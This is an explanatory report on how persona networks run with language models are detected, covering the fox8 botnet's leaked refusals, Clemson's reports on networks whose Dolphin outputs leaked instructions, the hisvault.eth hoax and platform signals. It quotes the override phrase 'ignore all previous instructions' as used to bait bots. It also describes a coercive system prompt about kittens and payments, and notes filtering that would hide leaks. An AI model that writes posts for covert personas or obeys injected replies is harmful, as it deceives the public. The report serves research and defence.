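# How persona networks run with language models have been exposed

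## What a persona network is, and who can see which part of it

A persona network is a set of social media accounts that pose as separate people but share one operator. The operator can be a single person, a company that sells the service, or a state body. Sockpuppets and troll farms are long-standing English terms for such accounts and operations. The Chinese term is "water army", and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports that one operator used it for its own accounts in the threat report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). In recent years some operators have used a language model, a program that produces text in response to a typed request, or prompt, to do the writing. The first well-documented case is fox8, a network of automated Twitter accounts described in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023).

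Many persona networks serve influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Others are run for money, such as the fox8 accounts, which mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and the personas used by romance scammers. Fake accounts can look much the same whatever their purpose, so the distinction matters less to an investigator than one might expect.

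### Before language models, and after

Operators ran such networks for years with paid staff. The best-known employer was the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, whose workers posed as Americans, among others. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) reports, citing former employees, that the agency counted daily posts and comments and the likes and retweets they received. The agency posted more than nine million tweets between 2014 and 2017. One of its invented people, "Jenna Abrams", drew a short article with a tweet about Kim Kardashian.

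Writing at that volume costs money. Copying is cheaper, but it leaves traces. In early 2020, an Iranian operation misspelled "U.S. Navy" as "U.S. navay", and Nimmo notes that the error let researchers track each place where somebody had pasted the original text without editing it. Operators also took strangers' photographs for their profiles, and some still do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes invented lawyers whose portraits apparently came from either social media or an image generator.

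OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) lists the jobs five operations had given its models by May of that year. The models wrote short comments and longer articles in several languages, made up names and biographies for accounts, translated, proofread and debugged simple code. Some operators also had them write replies to the network's own posts, so that a thread looked busy. According to OpenAI's June 2026 report, operators also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and used ChatGPT to extract usernames and format data for worksheets.

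The five operations of 2024 mixed AI output with posts that people had written by hand and memes from elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that scammers and hackers likewise added AI to routines they already had. AI made posts cheaper to produce and more polished. A model can word one complaint forty ways in grammatical English for an operator who speaks none, which weakens two older clues, identical sentences and the mistakes of non-native speakers.

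### One post, from prompt to publication

In this invented example, a firm has a client who wants to stop a port expansion. The firm runs forty accounts on one platform, including one under the name "Marge Pelletier", a fictitious retired school-bus driver.

The firm needs an email address and a social media account for Marge before it can post as her. The email provider sees the address, and the platform sees the account, including the date the firm opened it and the network address it used. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) calls email and internet providers "upstream" and social media platforms "downstream". Operators mostly use OpenAI's models in between, after they have their accounts and before they post.

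An employee prompts a model in his own language for ten comments against the port, in casual English, each written as if by a different resident and under 200 characters. Once the model responds, the AI developer, the company that provides the model and can see how its service is used, has the prompt, the comments and the employee's account data, which are together called developer records. If he connects through a VPN, which hides his location, the developer sees the VPN's address instead of his, but can still see the language of the prompt and when he uses the model.

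He then pastes the comments into a spreadsheet and gives one to each persona. Nobody outside the firm sees this step, and accidents happen here. If the model had turned down his request, it would have returned a refusal message, a standard reply that often identifies the model as an AI. A tired employee, or a script that nobody checks, can post that reply under Marge's name. Leaked model text includes refusal messages, prompts and error messages that an account posts publicly by mistake. In May 2024, OpenAI was already citing published refusals as proof that operators with new tools still make human errors.

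Marge posts her comment, and nine more residents follow within the hour. The platform sees the text, where each account logs in from, when it was active, and which other accounts share those habits. A platform signal is evidence that comes from accounts rather than wording, such as creation dates, locations, timing and links. Coordination means that accounts resemble or contact one another more than unconnected people would. The platform does not see the prompt, so as far as it can tell, a paid writer could have written Marge's comment.

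Her supposed neighbours see a name, a photograph and a complaint about lorries. A patient outsider, such as a journalist or an academic, can learn more, because some platform signals are public. These often include creation dates, follower counts and reposts, and some Facebook Pages also show their earlier names and the countries their administrators work from. Outsiders can also run the comment through a text detector, a program that estimates from wording alone whether a model wrote a text.

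Each of these three views of a comment is incomplete. On the developer's side, OpenAI acknowledges that it does not always know how its models' output is distributed, so its investigators have to search the public internet for the ten comments. A public post with the same text as an output in the developer's records is an exact match, but even light editing can prevent one. In February 2026, OpenAI described articles that differed from the model's version mainly because somebody had removed the em dashes, which many readers associate with AI.

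Developers also have trouble knowing which users to investigate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) that it runs classifiers (automatic sorting programs) over users' requests and the model's replies. But a request for ten comments about a port could come from a real campaigner. OpenAI says that single requests for translation or code can also look innocent, so its investigators go by patterns of behaviour over time. Operators often spread their work over several companies' models, so each developer sees only part of it. They can also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer then has no records of what they do, and only the platform and the outsiders are left to investigate.

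Exposing a network therefore depends heavily on whether those who see different parts of it share information. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shared leads with each other.

### Four stages of exposure

An investigation of Marge and the other thirty-nine personas has four stages. The first is a lead that prompts someone to look, such as a resident telling the platform that no such woman ever drove the school bus. The second is confirmation, which is later evidence that the accounts belong together or that a model wrote their posts. Those are separate findings. Forty logins from one office would establish that the accounts belong together but not who wrote the comments, and an exact match that links one comment to a model doesn't, on its own, show anything about the other accounts.

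Attribution means naming the person or body behind the network. A collection of guidance for investigators from the Carnegie Endowment (2022) treats it separately from collecting evidence. Attribution is often only partial. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI judged that one group of accounts likely originated in China but could not establish which institution the operators worked for. In the last stage, investigators publish what they found, the companies close the accounts, or both. A platform may well remove a network before anyone has attributed it. A platform can also shadowban an account, which means hiding its posts from others without telling the account's operator, and outsiders then have no announcement to go by.

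Published reports describe the later stages of an investigation in much more detail than the first lead. This is partly because of their format. OpenAI's October 2024 report sorts its cases under actor, behaviour and "completions" (what the model produced), with no category for how the inquiry began. Some of its case summaries mention a tip but don't name the source. Investigators may also leave out the first lead because publishing it would show other operators what to avoid, or because an informant asked for discretion. Three pages of exact matches in a report therefore don't establish that an exact match started the investigation. Investigators may have looked for matches only after a call from the platform.

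### The Breakout Scale

Many of these reports also rate how far a network's content travelled, usually on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published while he was head of investigations at the analysis company Graphika. He argued that outsiders cannot measure an operation's effect on people's opinions, because they seldom know its goal and cannot separate its effect from other influences, but that they can observe whether its content spreads from the community where the operator planted it into new ones. Nimmo calls each step a breakout and ranks operations from 1 to 6. His examples all predate the use of language models.

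| Category | What has happened | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The content stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or sits on several platforms without spreading | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network on three platforms that drew reactions only from its own accounts |
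| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press took it up |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | A fake website's story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | A celebrity or leading politician repeats it | A claim that Google hid bad news about Hillary Clinton, which the Russian outlet Sputnik amplified and Donald Trump repeated |
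| 6 | It brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | The leak of hacked Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

A rating applies to a single moment, so an operation can move up the scale and back down. The top category is unusual because a call for violence qualifies even if nobody reads it. Nimmo wanted investigators to treat such calls as urgent first and downgrade them later if necessary.

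OpenAI rated none of the five operations it reported in May 2024 above Category 2. In February 2026 it placed two at the low end of Category 4, in both cases because news websites had run their articles; their social media posts attracted little attention. One of its newest ratings, from June 2026, is a Category 1. Low scores are harder to interpret when an operator didn't seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality but fits poorly where wide exposure is unnecessary, as when a persona spends months befriending the members of a small group. For example, Marge would score a 1 if she persuaded four town councillors in private messages.

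### Rival answers to what gives a network away

People disagree about which evidence best exposes a persona network. Some point to operator error, because when somebody mistakenly posts leaked model text, any reader who comes across it has a first lead. Others emphasise platform signals, because forty accounts run from one office behave alike no matter who or what writes their comments. Others favour developer records, because only the AI developer can link a public post to the prompt behind it. Still others think model-written prose differs enough from human prose for investigators to find a network from the wording alone. Sceptics reply that all of these methods catch only careless operators, and that the careful ones are still posting.

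Meta's account of its work supports relying on platform signals, or is at least consistent with it. According to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, the company said in May 2024 that several operations it had recently removed used AI, and that this had not affected its ability to disrupt them. Meta has an obvious interest in making that claim.

The answers lead to different predictions about what happens when an operator changes something. If Marge's employers move to an open-weight model, the developer records stop. If they hire an attentive editor, the leaks stop and exact matches become rarer. The logins stay the same in both cases. The sceptics' claim is the hardest to test this way, because every published case concerns a network that somebody caught.

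## Operator error: how leaked refusals exposed the fox8 botnet

The best evidence for operator error comes from fox8. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, of Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, found the botnet in 2023 with a Twitter search that any user could have run. They also made their method public, which investigators seldom do. Yang wrote, "How did we find them? By searching 'as an AI language model' on Twitter!" in a tweet that appears in Protos' *X users manipulated by ChatGPT bots to visit malicious crypto sites*. Hendrix (2023), in *Researchers Identify False Twitter Personas Likely Powered by ChatGPT*, remarked that the discovery had not taken any "fancy forensic tools".

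### Why a model writes the phrase and a script posts it

Companies such as OpenAI train their models to turn down certain requests. One technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. In early 2023, ChatGPT's refusals typically consisted of an apology, the words "as an AI language model", and a statement of what the model could not do. A reporter got one by asking for a dark joke, according to Vice's *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet and It Has an Obvious Tell*. ChatGPT gave similar replies to harmless requests it could not fulfill, such as looking at a tweet when it had no access to Twitter.

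A person who gets a refusal in a chat window normally deletes it and tries again. A posting script publishes whatever text the model returns under the persona's name, including refusals, unless its programmer adds a check. According to *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, a basic keyword filter could reduce the problem. Fox8's operator apparently had no filter, or one that didn't work. In Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), Menczer attributed the discovery to coders who were "a bit sloppy".

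Many other people left chatbot messages in published text that spring. Vice found an Amazon review of a waist trimmer that began with the model identifying itself as an AI language model and agreeing to write a positive review. McKenzie Sadeghi, an analyst at NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, found hundreds of supposed news websites containing similar messages. She said in the Anchorage Daily News article *AI bots are everywhere now. These telltale words give them away* (2024) that many such sites run with "little to no human oversight".

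A single leaked refusal doesn't establish that a script was at work, because someone pasting text by hand can also post one by mistake, as with Marge Pelletier. But Yang and Menczer counted 1,205 tweets with leaked refusals in fox8, and employees probably wouldn't have read that many apologies and posted them anyway.

### Others had already tried the search

Yang and Menczer took the idea from two Twitter users, @conspirator0 and @jsrailton, whom they thank at the end of the study. In April 2023, @conspirator0, a researcher who calls himself Conspirador Norteño, reported what he took to be a spam network, whose accounts had posted a slightly different refusal: "I'm sorry, I cannot generate inappropriate or offensive content."

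According to Vice, the accounts he flagged had few followers and few tweets. He put the network at at least 59,645 accounts, most of them opened between 2010 and 2016. Some had old tweets on unrelated subjects followed by a gap of several years, so he suspected that somebody had hijacked or bought them. Vice's reporters then found several similar accounts, which tended to have posted the error message as well as tweets about Southeast Asian politics and cryptocurrency. Twitter had recently suspended all of the accounts the reporters found.

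On 17 April, Willison (2023), in *Latest Twitter search results for "as an AI language model"*, pointed to hundreds of accounts that a GPT model was clearly running. He added that someone could study what the accounts tweeted and whom they followed and retweeted if Twitter still had an affordable search API (a way for programs to retrieve tweets in bulk). Sadeghi and a colleague also noticed such posts on Twitter in April, which led them to the fake news sites.

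Several people therefore had much the same lead within a few weeks, and none of them needed internal data from Twitter or OpenAI.

### From 9,112 accounts to 1,140

Yang and Menczer added a way to use a phrase to find a network. They still had access to Twitter's historical search, and collected every tweet containing "as an ai language model" posted between 1 October 2022 and 23 April 2023, a total of 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

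They then checked 100 of the accounts by hand. They judged that 76% were probably people who had posted or retweeted something ChatGPT had written, and that the rest were probably bots. They warned that it was hard to be certain about any single account because the text reads so naturally.

The high share of humans is less surprising given how famous the phrase was by then. On 22 February 2023, Elon Musk reposted a meme based on the phrase, which drew over 71,700 likes in a day, according to Know Your Meme's *As an AI Language Model*. Some bots also post refusals without deceiving anyone. Vice mentions @ReplyGPT, a popular bot that answered people openly and returned the error message when it could not fulfil a request. An investigator who treated every hit as a fake persona would have been wrong in about three out of four cases.

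During the hand check, Yang and Menczer noticed that some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites: fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. (The first is unrelated to fox8.com, a legitimate news outlet.) They extracted the 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and named the group after the first site.

The websites looked like ordinary news outlets, but they named no editorial staff and took all their articles from established publications such as Vox and Forbes. Pop-up windows urged visitors to install suspicious software. Two of the domains were registered on 8 February 2023 and the third the next day, with the owner's identity hidden. All three sites led to the same IP address and appeared to use the same WordPress theme. Websites with different owners can share an IP address, since hosting companies put many customers on one machine. But unconnected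 owners are much less likely to also choose the same design and pop-ups and register their domains within a day of each other.

This step left many suspicious accounts behind. If the 100 accounts were representative, about 2,200 of the 9,112 were bots, and fox8 makes up only about half of those. Because the sample is small, the remainder could be anywhere from about 300 to 1,800 accounts. Some of these may have belonged to Conspirador Norteño's network, and others to hobbyists or to operators nobody has investigated.

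### What the operator had asked for

Yang and Menczer next downloaded up to 200 recent tweets from each fox8 account and sorted the 1,205 leaked ones by hand.

| Kind of leaked tweet | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, hateful or negative content | 980 | 81.3% | A refusal that cites OpenAI's content policy |
| Tasks beyond the model | 148 | 12.3% | A statement that the model cannot browse Twitter to reply to specific tweets |
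| Other forbidden content | 49 | 4.1% | A refusal to give investment advice or predict share prices |
| Positive content | 23 | About 2% | A cheerful message, from a self-described AI language model, proposing a positivity hashtag |
| Other | 5 | Under 1% | A joke that an AI does not have to pay taxes yet |

A refusal usually indicates what the user wanted, so outsiders can infer something about the operator's prompts without seeing them. The most useful tweets are those about tasks the model couldn't do. Many of them are replies to other accounts, and some contain requests for more information. Yang and Menczer infer that the operator used ChatGPT to hold conversations as well as to write new posts. The script may have given the model a link to someone's tweet, or requested a reply to it, without including the tweet's text. Some of these conversations were between two fox8 accounts.

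The 81.3% figure overstates the share of the operator's prompts that asked for something harmful. Yang and Menczer point out that malicious prompts are more likely to produce a refusal, so they are bound to be overrepresented among the leaks. Harmless requests, such as for a comment about bitcoin, would have left no trace in the table.

The categories also depend on what the model wrote back, since only the operator and OpenAI have the prompts. Yang and Menczer take the 980 refusals to mean that the operator asked for harmful or negative content, and they may well be right. But if the script asked for a reply to a stranger's abusive tweet, ChatGPT could have given the same refusal because of the stranger's words.

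In the 23 positive tweets and the tax joke, the model didn't refuse. It did roughly what the operator wanted, but it dropped the persona and mentioned being an AI. An operator who filtered out only messages beginning "I'm sorry" would have missed them.

Some of the leaks mention OpenAI, which is the main reason for thinking that the operator used ChatGPT and not another company's model. The leaks are strong evidence that a model wrote the tweets they appear in, but weaker evidence that it wrote the rest. The accounts had posted about 150 tweets each, or about 170,000 altogether, and the leaks Yang and Menczer counted make up less than 1% of that total. The two researchers say they can't guarantee that a model wrote all the other content.

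### How the accounts behaved

A single fox8 account would probably have passed for a person interested in cryptocurrency. Yang and Menczer found that most accounts were over seven years old, though some dated from 2023. Most had a profile description, which commonly mentioned cryptocurrencies or blockchains. On average, the accounts had 74 followers and followed 140 accounts. Many occasionally posted selfies that the operator had copied from Instagram or other websites. Yang and Menczer don't explain how a network with websites from February 2023 came to have such old accounts. The operator may have bought or hijacked them, as Conspirador Norteño suspected had happened in the network he studied.

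The accounts looked much less natural as a group. People use Twitter in very different ways; some only retweet, while others mostly argue in replies. The fox8 accounts all mixed these activities in similar proportions, averaging 25.6% original tweets, 36.1% replies and 38.4% retweets or quotes, while a comparison set of human accounts varied widely. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single program used fixed probabilities to decide what every account did next and how often.

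The pattern of followers was also too even. On average, each account had 13.7 followers from inside the botnet and followed 13.4 other members, and most accounts were fairly close to that average. In ordinary communities, a few people have a great many followers and most have few. *Kai-Cheng Yang: The Social Bots are Coming* (2023), on the blog My heart's in Accra, summarises a talk in which Yang described this missing "long tail" as a sign that somebody had arranged the connections.

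Yang and Menczer then tested whether the accounts replied to one another more than people with a shared interest would. They compared fox8 with the 7,972 other accounts that had posted the phrase, because these people had at least talked about AI. Random Twitter users would have been a poor comparison, since strangers there hardly ever reply to each other. The chance that one given account had replied to another was 0.2% in fox8 and 0.016% in the comparison group, about a twelfth as high. Retweets showed a similar pattern, and accounts in one group very rarely replied to accounts in the other.

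Much of the twelvefold difference comes from the sizes of the groups. The comparison group is seven times as large as fox8, but people in a larger community don't reply to proportionally more people. In fox8, 0.2% of the other 1,139 members is about 2.3 reply partners for an average account. In the comparison group, 0.016% of 7,971 is about 1.3. The fox8 accounts still replied to one another more, but by less than a factor of two on this measure. The comparison group probably had bots of its own, and if some of these replied to each other, they would have made the difference look smaller than it was. The even follower counts and the matching websites are better evidence that one operator ran the whole network.

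Most of the hashtags that fox8 accounts shared concerned cryptocurrency, as did most of the outside accounts they retweeted and replied to. One of those outside accounts was @GlobalEconNews, the official account of one of the three websites, and fox8 accounts filled its replies, retweets and likes. Only around 3% of an average fox8 account's tweets linked to the websites. The text with the link often had little to do with the article, and sometimes it was a refusal.

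Yang said in his talk that somebody had probably set up the network to manipulate cryptocurrency markets. Menczer wrote in 2026 that the bots were involved in crypto scams. The pop-ups suggest that the operator may also have wanted visitors to install something. Hendrix judged that the three websites likely had the same anonymous owner, but the published research does not identify fox8's operator.

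### Members missing from the count

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* describes the 1,140 fox8 accounts as all the accounts that linked to any of the three websites, but the count appears to cover only accounts found by searching for the phrase. That search found 9,112 accounts. The comparison group, made up of accounts that posted the phrase but did not belong to fox8, has 7,972. The difference is exactly 1,140. Every counted member had therefore posted the phrase, if only by retweeting it, since the search also picked up retweets. The count excludes any account that promoted the same websites but never posted the phrase.

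These figures come from the July 2023 preprint. The journal version of *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, published in May 2024, gives the same total in its abstract and says the accounts were identified "through heuristics". The Observatory on Social Media's downloadable *Fox8-23 AI-powered social bot dataset* (2023) also contains 1,140 bots. So 1,140 is better read as the number of fox8 accounts caught leaking than as the size of fox8.

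The botnet may have included many more accounts that never leaked a refusal, though nobody knows how many. The 1,205 leaks came from 1,140 accounts, so few accounts leaked more than once. If leaks struck all accounts at random and equally often, repeats this rare would mean that most accounts never leaked and that the full network was several times larger than the count. This is a rough inference, not a claim Yang and Menczer make. It would fail if Twitter suspended accounts soon after their first leak, or if the operator stopped using them, because those accounts would have had little chance to leak again.

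The follower figures also allow for uncounted members. The average fox8 account had 74 followers, and only about 14 of them were counted members. The other 60 or so could have been ordinary users, other operators' bots, or fox8 accounts that never posted a leaked refusal.

A search for the three web addresses, without the phrase, would have largely settled this. Such a search is now much harder because Twitter suspended free API access for researchers. Yang and Menczer warned that repeating their analysis might be impossible.

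### What came from the leaks and what came from the links

Yang and Menczer first used leaked text to narrow the hundreds of millions of accounts on Twitter to 9,112 worth examining, without help from the platform or OpenAI. The text was also part of the confirmation, because a refusal that names OpenAI is good evidence that a model wrote that particular tweet.

But the phrase could not show which accounts belonged together. Most of the accounts that posted it were not bots, and the bots could have had many different operators. Shared links distinguished the fox8 accounts from the rest and established the known extent of the network, within the limits of the original search. The matching websites and regular behaviour supported the conclusion that the group had one operator. Even in this case, the strongest example of exposure through operator error, the error provided the lead and much of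 the remaining evidence came from platform signals.

Investigators might not have found fox8 without the leaks. Yang and Menczer write that investigators could use the shared links, hashtags and mutual replies to detect the accounts, and the crowd of bots around @GlobalEconNews was in public view. But Yang and Menczer already knew where to look. In his talk, Yang described the accounts as very hard to spot otherwise, and the detection programs he and Menczer tried on them mostly failed.

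The operator could have kept the accounts out of Yang and Menczer's search with a line of code that discarded any text containing the phrase. Yang and Menczer expected other operators to be more careful. Such a filter would not have changed the three websites, the stolen selfies or the suspiciously even follower counts, but the researchers would have needed another reason to look at them.

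## Leaked prompts and error messages since fox8, and leaks that were staged

For a while after fox8, many operators still did not filter out leaked model text. Leaks helped researchers expose two large political networks in 2024, and another leak turned up in a network reported in 2025. In the later cases, investigators relied less on leaks and identified some networks by their timing and wording instead. By mid-2024, leaks were familiar enough that somebody faked one.

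### Instructions posted by mistake

The Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University reported both 2024 networks. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes at least 686 accounts on X that had made more than 130,000 posts, all replies to other people. The political replies usually supported Donald Trump and other Republicans or attacked Democrats. Many other replies were about sport, probably as camouflage.

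On 7 May 2024, one of the accounts replied to a post by Senator Sherrod Brown with "Hey there, I'm an AI language model trained by OpenAI" and offered to help. The reply wasn't a refusal, and a search for "as an AI language model", the phrase in fox8's posts, would have missed it.

In June the operator switched to Dolphin, an open-weight model tuned to refuse fewer requests than most. The leaks continued because Dolphin often added its name to a tweet, or a note that it had followed its instructions, and the operator's software posted those too. One tweet about immigration ended with a note that it did not mention Israel, "as specified in the instructions". Other tweets included notes that they did not repeat the original post, mention gambling or exceed the character limit.

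These notes show more of the operator's prompts than fox8's refusals did, because they list his rules. They also suggest that the model received the post it was supposed to answer, since otherwise he would have had no reason to tell it not to repeat the text.

Some of the leaks mentioned kittens and a $2,000 tip, which made no sense until Linvill and Warren traced them to a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before any request. Dolphin's creator, Eric Hartford, had published it on his blog. According to the prompt, the model and its mother receive $2,000 each time the model obeys, and a kitten is killed each time it refuses. Dolphin still refused at least once, and claimed in a note that refusing would save kittens.

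The leaks are strong evidence of which models the operator used, but the published evidence that all 686 accounts belong together is weaker. Linvill and Warren describe habits the accounts shared, but they don't explain how they used the accounts that leaked to identify the rest. They also don't name an operator. They thought a domestic campaign was the most likely explanation, because the work seemed too elaborate for a lone enthusiast and the choice of targets unlike that of a foreign state.

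The hub noticed the Rwandan network after a group of media outlets published "Rwanda Classified" at the end of May 2024. This was a set of reports on the suspicious death of a journalist who had criticised the government. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) reported a coordinated network on X that promoted President Paul Kagame and his party. The network included at least 464 accounts, which had produced over 650,000 messages since January, according to Morgan Wack's article in The Conversation, *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024).

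Some of those messages included the instructions for writing them. Wack writes that mistakes like these allowed the team to track associated accounts, and that consistent posting patterns also helped. He doesn't quote the instructions, but a leaked instruction can be more useful for tracking than a refusal because it may contain themes and hashtags to search for. It is less clear what first drew the team's attention, but it could have been the flood of pro-government posts from these accounts in discussion of the reports.

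The leak also led to an investigation by OpenAI, whose *Rwandan election content* (2024) credits Clemson's report with the initial lead. OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts in Rwanda, then banned new ones that appeared afterward.

### A model's reply among the website tags

The International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian outlet, made a similar mistake on its own website. According to OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), people linked to IUVM used OpenAI's models to write and proofread articles, headlines and website tags, the keywords that file an article under a topic. They typically generated the articles a day before publication, but they generated the tags immediately before it, so OpenAI thinks a program handled the tagging.

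On one article about Iranian missiles, the first two tags contained part of the model's reply. The program had presumably treated everything the model returned as keywords, including its introduction to the list. OpenAI calls the slip "suggestive of automation (or poor proofreading)". Both explanations fit, since a person who had read the tags would have deleted those two.

Researchers had studied IUVM since 2018, and the FBI had seized its earlier domains in 2020, so nobody needed the tags to find it. But the tags confirmed to outside readers that a model was used for the website. The same OpenAI report mentions model refusals posted by Bad Grammar, a Russian network on Telegram.

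### Networks found with one leak, or none

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 accounts on X that mostly praised members of the second Trump administration. Alethea, a company that tracks manipulation online, found one apparent leak among the accounts' posts. It included the words "Apologies for any confusion, but I'm simply here to assist you with your request".

Alethea's analysts tried to reproduce the message with several companies' models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned it word for word after a prompt that might have broken its rules, but answered the same prompt normally at other times. The analysts call this suggestive but not conclusive. Gemini also attributed the message to a Google model when they asked about it, but that adds little evidence because chatbots can't reliably identify which models produce a given phrase.

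The network averaged 390 posts a day over 90 days, so its one leak came among about 35,000 posts. Fox8's rate was roughly one in 140. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Yang and Menczer found fox8's accounts by their leaks, while Alethea may have missed some leaks in the later network. Even so, a search for leaked text would have found an account or two at best. Alethea connected the accounts mainly through shared creation dates, reused profile pictures and similar posting behaviour.

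A network in Ghana may have been exposed without a leak. Dimitriadis, head of research at NewsGuard, reported in *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation* that 171 fake accounts were using ChatGPT to promote the ruling party before the December 2024 election. In Rest of World's *Phony X accounts are meddling in Ghana's election* (2024), he says the researchers became suspicious when they noticed regular patterns in timing and style, and then ran the posts through a text detector. The article mentions no leaked text. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) describes a campaign for the ruling party's candidate, linked to the company DigitSol, but doesn't mention the 171 accounts. The two campaigns may be unrelated.

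Green Cicada, a network associated with China, is the only one of these networks that researchers have reported on twice. In August 2024, the Australian security company CyberCX (2024) identified at least 5,000 accounts on X, most of them dormant. The company used patterns in the network's malformed outputs to work out what kind of system was running it, and noticed that the operators were correcting their errors over time. CyberCX warned that a more mature version would be extremely difficult for anyone other than X to detect.

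In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) reported the return of Green Cicada in February 2026. The accounts claimed to be from Australia, the United States or the Philippines. The report's abstract cites the coordination of the messages and the structure of the content as evidence that a model was involved, and does not mention a leak. According to ASPI's *X’s pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap*, X suspended the network after the Australian news site Crikey asked about it. The researchers had told Crikey of technical and behavioural similarities with the 2024 network, but these do not show that the same people ran both.

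### Replying with new instructions

Some users try to provoke a leak. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) describes people replying to suspected bots with phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", followed by a new request. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Suppose Marge Pelletier's employers had let a script run her account. When a stranger replied to her, the script would copy his words into a prompt, below the firm's standing instructions, and send the prompt to the model. The model receives both as text and can't reliably distinguish the firm's instructions from the stranger's. If he told it to ignore everything above and write a poem about tulips, the model might well do so, and the script would post the poem under Marge's name.

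D'Souza (2024), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, reports that suspected Green Cicada accounts gave a stock response identifying them as AI when replies to them contained phrases such as "I leave it to your discretion".

An account that ignores bait may still be automated, because whether baiting can work depends on how the operator has set up the account. OpenAI (2024) describes a network it calls Bet Bot, which used a model to analyse posts and comments and draft replies, so a stranger's words could reach the model. In another operation, which OpenAI (2024) calls Corrupt Comment, fake accounts posted comments under other people's tweets, but the operator had not generated the comments as replies, so a stranger's instructions would have had no effect. The 686 accounts in *Digital Yard Signs* also did not respond when people replied to them. In principle, somebody could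 have baited them by putting an instruction in a post they were about to answer, though Linvill and Warren don't report trying this.

An account that writes a poem about tulips when prompted may equally be run by a person. Anyone accused of being a bot can write the poem as a joke, or paste one from ChatGPT in a few seconds. The same stock response from many accounts, as D'Souza describes, is much harder to explain as a joke, but it still doesn't identify the operator.

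### The Russian account that ran out of credit

On 18 June 2024, an X account called hisvault.eth posted what looked like an error message while arguing with another user. According to the Daily Dot (2024), the message implied that the account's ChatGPT credits had expired. It gave the origin as "RU" and included a prompt, in Russian, to argue in English for the Trump administration. The account soon began replying to people again.

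*Hoax* (2024), a case study from OpenAI's October report, concludes that the message could not have come from OpenAI's models and that someone appears to have written it by hand. The message imitated JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, but was not valid JSON and had the wrong name for the model. The activity probably originated in the United States.

OpenAI also found that its models had written earlier posts by the same account. The user had mostly told the model to be argumentative, and the resulting comments covered fantasy gaming, motorcycles and whether the world is flat. People who called hisvault.eth a bot were partly right, since a model had written some of its comments, but the claim that Russia was paying for it was made up. Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024) describes the hoax as only appearing to use OpenAI's services, which is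 true of the error message but not of the earlier posts.

In one screenshot, the original post had five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Tweets about it spread at least a thousand times further and led to enquiries from mainstream media. OpenAI placed the hoax at the upper end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale. The October report lists its influence cases in descending order of spread, and the hoax comes first, ahead of every real operation.

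### Telling a leak from a joke

Some users doubted the post at the time, as the Daily Dot noted in October. Much of what they needed was in public view.

Repetition is the most useful sign that a leak is real. A script that leaks once tends to leak again, often on other accounts, as fox8's did. Dolphin's notes and signatures appeared frequently in the Clemson network. Anyone could have read Hartford's prompt and made a joke about kittens, but to fake these leaks a hoaxer would have needed to plant variations on it among hundreds of accounts that otherwise posted about elections and baseball. The hisvault.eth message appeared only once, but that alone doesn't prove it was staged, since Alethea's leak was also a single post and was probably real.

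Investigators can check the wording against what a model or service returns, as Alethea did with Gemini. The hisvault.eth message fails this test on its syntax and on the model's name. Its contents are also suspicious, because there is no reason for an error about unpaid credit to include the user's country or repeat his instructions, but the joke depended on both. Format alone doesn't prove whether a message is real, since an operator's own badly written script could garble a genuine error and a careful hoaxer can copy the correct format.

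Account history is harder to interpret. The earlier posts by hisvault.eth included comments that a model really had written, and the Daily Dot says the account had frequently supported Trump. Both fit a Russian bot, but the quarrels about motorcycles and a flat earth fit better with somebody who enjoyed starting arguments. Investigators can learn more from an account's history when they can compare it with the histories of other accounts, and here there were no others. OpenAI could check the account's posts against its own records, but it didn't publish its finding until almost four months after the joke had spread.

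## Platform signals: accounts that behave alike

Unlike the hisvault.eth hoax, a persona network gives investigators dozens or hundreds of accounts to compare, and those accounts usually share more than opinions. The firm behind Marge Pelletier has to open or buy forty accounts, find forty portraits and have somebody log in and post, probably in office hours. Doing these jobs in bulk saves money but gives the accounts matching creation dates, matching habits or a shared network address. A language model can't give each account its own telephone in its own house, or a ten-year history of everyday posts.

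The argument for looking at behaviour instead of wording is that AI can disguise who wrote the comments but does little to change the expensive parts of the operation. An operator can pay to disguise those too, with older accounts, separate devices and proxy servers, which make traffic appear to come from somewhere else. The argument therefore depends on how many operators pay for this and how much the people looking for them can see.

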